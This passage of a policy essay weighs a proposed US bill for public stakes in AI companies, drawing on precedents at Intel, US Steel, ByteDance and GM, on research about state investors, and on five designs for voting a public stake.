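| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undisclosed | A national fund | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | US government | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, possibly rising | Anthropic | Undisclosed, but probably nobody |

Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own stock, even through a subsidiary, so Anthropic's fund would share some of the company's wealth without giving the public any control. OpenAI's 5% stake would bring little control even if it carried votes, because the company's non-profit foundation appoints the directors. Both offers are much better suited to spreading money than to making AI safer. But according to the bill's findings, Anthropic has separately proposed a national sovereign wealth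 fund that would "shape the sector's behavior".

### Intel, US Steel and ByteDance

Opponents of the bill fear that politicians would run the AI companies. The US and Chinese governments have already taken stakes in large companies, and their influence has depended much more on special rights than on the number of shares they hold.

In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants that Congress had funded earlier. According to Intel's announcement, the government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and must vote with the board except on a limited set of matters. This gives it less freedom to vote as it chooses than an ordinary pension fund has. The same terms at an AI developer could work against safety. If a 10% holder always sided with the board, a safety proposal that the board opposed would need 56% of all the other votes to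 pass.

Intel still came under political pressure. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over business ties to China. The government owned no Intel stock at the time, so a promise to vote passively would not have prevented the demand.

The government has much more power at US Steel, where it holds one golden share with no claim on profits. US Steel issued the share in June 2025 to win approval for its purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the president veto certain plant closures, transfers of jobs abroad and a move of the headquarters. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company's chief executive that the administration would not allow it, and US Steel reversed its decision.

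This veto worked faster than any shareholder campaign at an AI company has. It also supports the critics, because the government obtained the share in a national security review but used it to protect local jobs. A golden share created to stop dangerous AI models could likewise be used to protect a data centre in a swing state.

In 2021 a company owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The Financial Times later reported that the state's director had a say in strategy and in who oversaw the company's content. Chinese regulators already had many ways to control ByteDance, so it is hard to tell how much control the stake added. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Chinese government's investments in AI companies also often carry decision-making rights.

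These powers pass to whoever wins the next election. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, opposes stakes in big AI companies partly because of what Democrats might do with them. Mueller (2026) found in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that by October, progressives were considering how to use government stakes for their own goals.

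### What happens to companies when states invest

In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson compared about a thousand purchases of listed shares by sovereign wealth funds with similar purchases by private investors. Share prices rose after both kinds, but less when the buyer was a state fund. Over the next three years, the companies state funds bought into also had falling returns on assets and slower sales growth. The gap was wider when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a large stake.

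Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the gap to political influence, and the results for board seats support this explanation. Sanders's bill would give the government both board seats and a very large stake, so investors would probably mark the shares down by more than dilution alone would. But an AI company that delayed a model for extra tests would also report lower profits and slower sales growth. The study did not measure benefits to outsiders, so it cannot show whether a state investor wasted money or spent it on useful precautions.

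Evidence on how state-owned companies behave is mixed. In *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos found that state-owned companies had better environmental ratings than private ones across more than forty countries. Such ratings depend heavily on what companies report about their own policies. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro studied violations in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) and found that government-owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise the public ones.

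Konisky and Teodoro's result is more worrying for AI safety because it is easier to make policies look good than a record of violations. However, local governments owned most of the facilities outright, and some may have been too poor to comply. A rich AI company half-owned by the federal government could afford to comply, though regulators might find it just as awkward to punish.

### When the regulator shares the profit

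The federal government already collects 21% of AI companies' profits in tax. A safety rule that reduced one company's profits by $10 billion would cost the government $2.1 billion in tax revenue. If the government also owned half of the company, it would lose half of the remaining $7.9 billion, for a total loss of $6.05 billion.

The rule might also prevent losses at banks and other companies, but the government would collect only 21% of those savings in tax. With a half-share in the AI company, it would gain revenue overall only if the rule saved other companies more than 2.9 times what it cost. The ratio would be 1.2 with a 5% stake and one with no stake. Governments care about more than revenue, but voters would notice the loss too, because the bill's supporters promise every American more than $1,000 a year. A safety law that lowered AI share prices by 30% would eventually cut those payments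 by roughly $300 a year per person.

The bill gives the commission no regulatory powers, which should reduce the conflict of interest inside government agencies. Congress would still have one, because it would write safety laws and also decide how to spend the fund's payments. A government can have this conflict without owning shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, so the government now profits from relaxing a security rule.

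The General Motors case shows how hard it is to tell whether ownership affected a safety decision. The US government owned part of the company from 2009 until December 2013. In 2010 the federal road safety agency reviewed complaints that airbags were failing in some GM cars, and declined to investigate. The cause was a faulty ignition switch, which GM's compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. GM began recalling the cars two months after the government sold its last shares. But the agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned no GM stock, and GM later admitted misleading regulators. Ownership may have had nothing to do with the 2010 decision, but any government that owned half of an AI company and approved a dangerous model from it would face the same suspicion.

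### The critics and their alternatives

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), who study how AI affects democracy, make this conflict their main objection. They share the senator's wish for public control of AI, but expect public ownership to push the government towards weaker regulation and faster adoption. They think AI billionaires accept the idea because they hope to gain more from favourable policies than they give up.

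Norway is their main example, but it doesn't fit well. They blame the country's slow climate action partly on its fund's stakes in oil companies. Norway depends on oil mostly because it taxes petroleum heavily, owns part of its oil fields directly and holds two thirds of the producer Equinor. Those interests support the broader warning about governments that depend on an industry for revenue, but the fund's small holdings in foreign oil companies add little to Norway's dependence.

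Sanders and Schneier would raise money by taxing, for instance, the energy that data centres use or the text that AI models process. They would influence AI through a "public option", models that public institutions build and run as an alternative to commercial ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model trained on public supercomputers. They admit that it does not seriously compete with the best commercial models, but consider it much more transparent.

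Sanders and Schneier's plan avoids putting politicians on company boards, but a tax on AI use would also give the government a reason to want AI use to grow. Customers could see from a public model that openness about testing is practical, but it could not stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model. The plan therefore still depends on regulation for safety, which they also favour.

Free-market critics object to public ownership itself. Reason treats the tax as a seizure of property. The American Action Forum expects government directors to slow innovation, protect established companies from new rivals and steer contracts towards companies with White House connections. It also doubts that directors who all pursue the same five goals could avoid coordinating competing companies, whatever the bill says. That doubt is reasonable, but the think tank goes too far in calling common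 ownership generally illegal. Federal law restricts people from serving on the boards of rival companies, but index funds can lawfully own shares in them.

A slower pace would be a drawback for most products, but it would help if a model needed more testing. These critics do not propose another way to catch such models, so their case is incomplete as an argument about safety.

### Five ways to vote a public stake

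Congress could give the public a share of AI profits without giving a commission such broad powers. The table compares five ways to handle the votes.

| Design | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No votes | Politicians cannot use the shares to run the company | Any influence over safety |
| Votes in proportion to other holders | Large decisions can still reach the required turnout | Any independent influence over safety |
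| Independent trustee | Expertise, and distance from elections | Direct accountability to voters |
| Votes on a short list of safety matters | Influence where it is most useful, and predictability | Flexibility when a new danger appears |
| Citizens instruct the vote | Democratic legitimacy | Speed, expertise and probably turnout |

Giving the government non-voting shares would strengthen whoever controls the company. If the government took half of a company in non-voting stock, a founder with 60% of the votes would keep all of those votes but own half as much of the business. The founder would then bear less of the financial cost of a safety measure, but also less of the cost of an accident.

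Proportional voting usually doesn't change the outcome. If other shareholders split 60 to 40, the government splits its votes 60 to 40 too. At a company with a dominant founder, the government would mostly copy the founder, unless the rules required it to copy only outside shareholders. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury agreed to vote most of its Citigroup shares proportionally, but it kept the right to vote as it chose on directors and major transactions.

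Independent trustees could also hold the government's shares, as three trustees did with its controlling stake in the insurer AIG after the government rescued the company. A trust for AI could include people who understand dangerous-capability tests, and could act within days. Similar bodies at companies have a poor record, though. Fortune reports that only three companies have given guardians of their mission the power to override investors, and that one of those arrangements failed spectacularly and another has broken down once. The third is Anthropic's. A government trust would at least answer to a public owner, which could change the trust's rules by law.

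A short list of decisions requiring the government's consent could cover releasing a model that fails a dangerous-capability test, transferring its weights to another company, and any weakening of the company's rule for halting training. The government would need a golden share or a class vote, since ordinary shareholders do not vote on these decisions. The list would have to define a failed test precisely, or the company could choose easy tests. US Steel's experience also suggests leaving jobs and factories off the list.

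Citizens could direct how their shares are voted by choosing among a few published policies, such as "always support outside testing". Individual investors in American companies vote only about a third of their shares, and people who had never chosen to invest would probably take part even less. Companies could also campaign for favourable votes through AI products that many citizens use every day. A randomly chosen panel of a few hundred people, with time to hear experts, would be better at setting the general policy, but it could not meet in time to decide on a release planned for the following week.

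The Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary standards that sovereign wealth funds agreed in 2008, are a partial test of these designs. Under the principles, a fund should publish its general approach to voting and use its ownership rights in a way that protects the financial value of its investments. It may make investment decisions for non-financial reasons if it discloses those reasons in advance. Its managers should also act independently of the government, and the fund should not exploit inside information from the state.

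Sanders's bill would do well on disclosing votes and its goals, but it conflicts with the principle on financial value because it tells directors to pursue those goals even at the company's expense. All five designs could satisfy the principles if the government published clear rules, although a veto over profitable models would be hard to reconcile with the principle on financial value. The funds wrote the principles largely to reassure countries that foreign states would not use investments for political ends. The principles offer little guidance on what a government should do with half of a domestic industry.

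For AI safety, the best arrangement would probably combine three of the designs. An independent trustee would vote on the short list of safety matters, copy outside shareholders' votes on everything else, and publish the reason for each decision, leaving out details that could help an attacker. This would require much less than a half-share, since even a single golden share can carry a veto. Congress could also give an independent regulator the same veto by law, which would extend it to developers in which the government owned nothing. The regulator would also have no financial stake in the companies to protect.
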